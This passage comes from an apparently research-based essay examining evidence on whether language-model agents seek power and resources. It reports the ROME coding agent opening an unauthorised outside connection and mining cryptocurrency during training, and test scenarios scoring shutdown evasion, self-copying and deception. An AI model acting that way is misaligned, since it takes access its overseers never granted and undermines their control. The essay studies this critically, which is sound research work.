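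An agent's written reasoning can differ from what it does, as in one full response published by Masumori and Ikegami. The agent had 343 units of energy and could see ten energy sources, the nearest two moves away. Reaching it would have used four units and gained 50. The agent wrote that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation" and then stayed where it was. Someone who read only the text would have recorded a plan to acquire resources. The agent had been prompted to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which could produce a narrative whether or not that narrative guided the action.

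Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival-oriented reasoning from human text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A direct test would compare models trained with and without such text, or at least replace "die", "kill" and "energy" with invented words while explaining the same rules.

### What reinforcement training adds

If reinforcement learning were the main reason language models acquire resources, a model should acquire more of them after that training. The closest available comparison is *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from different stages of its training. Each version answered the same 76 written scenarios, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers showed behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself or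 deceiving people.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement began. The further increase from 38.2 to 46.1 per cent is a difference of six scenarios, well within the margin of error. A second judging model also agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the first stage in the table and the final model, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed in the opposite direction. The two judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4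 per cent.

This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement always makes models more inclined towards instrumental goals, but it hardly tests whether reinforcement can teach them to acquire resources. None of the six behaviours tested is acquiring resources as such. The method rewards answers that can be checked automatically, mainly in mathematics and coding. A model that solves equations gets no practice at holding money or computing time, so the training could not reinforce a habit of collecting them. A suitable test would train agents on long tasks where extra resources help, then remove the benefit and see whether the agents still collect them.

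The scenarios also measure what a model writes, which depends heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes adding a short ending to the prompts of the same test. The rate for the same version of Qwen3-30B was 81.7 per cent when the ending encouraged instrumental behaviour and 2.8 per cent when the ending discouraged it. This difference is more than twice as large as any between OLMo's training stages, and is easier to reconcile with a model that can take on either role than with one that has a fixed drive.

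Other measures of power-seeking in language models are often just as indirect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, lists refusing to shut down and cheating at chess among the usual examples, neither of which involves acquiring resources.

### The ROME agent and cryptocurrency mining

ROME is a coding agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long programming tasks with software tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the alerts kept recurring, and they coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. They report that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used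 some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, a way of earning digital money with computing work. The prompts contained no instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

Press reports in March 2026 made the episode sound like deliberate acquisition. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described a "side hustle", and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to the theory of convergent instrumental goals. Oramas (2026) went further in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, writing that the agent had apparently determined that more computing and financial capacity would help with its tasks.

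The developers' account of the incident contains no such reasoning. They call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a goal that it served. Mining also uses computing capacity, so it could help only if the agent had some use for the money. The reinforcement stage used coding tasks with outcomes that tests could check, and mined coins probably wouldn't help a program pass those tests.

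Training could still have reinforced mining by accident if the agent mined in runs that passed the tests. But the developers don't mention any reward for mining, and they write that the violations recurred "with no clear temporal pattern". A reinforced habit should have become more frequent, unless something else held it back.

Explaining the mining as imitation requires the fewest extra assumptions. Before reinforcement learning, the developers had trained the model on code from about a million public repositories and on recorded behaviour from stronger models. Public code includes mining programs, so the agent had probably encountered the necessary steps. Reinforcement learning then involves so many attempts that even rare behaviour will turn up. If an agent had a one in 10,000 chance of starting to mine in any attempt, 100,000 attempts would produce about ten cases, even if the agent had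 no plan to mine and received no reward for it.

The evidence only weakly favours imitation, because the report of the incident doesn't include the agent's commands or what it wrote before issuing them. It would help to know where the coins were supposed to go. An account number copied from public code would point to imitation. If the agent had created a new account, saved the password and later tried to spend the money on something its task needed, that would be good evidence of reasoning. The developers could also take saved versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, run them on the same tasks, and count how often each one starts mining.

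### Altering a representation of power

A researcher could avoid relying on the agent's written reasons by finding an internal state that represents power or resources, changing it and measuring how much the agent then acquires. *Representation Engineering* reports the closest experiment. The researchers gave Llama 2 language models descriptions of situations involving different amounts of power and looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that separated the descriptions by amount of power. The direction ranked new situations correctly 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a similar measure of morality. The situations covered ten kinds of power, including coercive, political, military and economic power, so much of what the direction captured was probably social power.

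For the intervention, the researchers trained small additions to the network that shifted its activity towards the pattern produced by an instruction to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character, or towards the opposite. They then had the models play 30 text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The benchmark's power score adds up physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and social influence (*Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025).

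Shifting the activity away from power and immorality lowered the power score by 5 to 6 per cent in the two models tested. Shifting it towards them raised the score by less than 2 per cent, and the smaller model's game reward fell by 14 per cent. The shifts had some effect on behaviour, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of power because the researchers changed immorality at the same time. An agent that steals and threatens less may end up with less money even if its interest in money is unchanged. The shift also came from instructions to play a character, so it tests imitation better than it tests reasoning about what resources are for.

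No published experiment seems to have altered a language model's internal state for resources alone and then measured how much the agent gathered. As with the Sokoban agent's next box, a state that can be read from the model may have little effect on what it does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified a model's representation of its uncertainty about the next word, but changing that representation across its whole range barely altered the actual uncertainty. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a state that predicted how committed an agent was to its next action, but the interventions tried there couldn't reliably control that action.

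The intervention method may also be at fault. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard way of adding a direction to a model's activity shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. In its experiments, a component making up only 1 to 5 per cent of the added vector's squared length could reverse the intended effect when used alone.

A better experiment would look for an internal state common to descriptions of money, tools and computing time that never mention power, ambition or wrongdoing. The researchers would then raise and lower that state while agents played a version of the energy game without a forbidden source, again with a random change as a control. They would also need a condition in which the agents know that extra energy is useless. If raising the state made agents take more energy only when they could use it, the concept would be contributing to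 their reasoning about means to an end. If they took more in both conditions, the state would be working more like a liking for resources or an instruction to play someone greedy.
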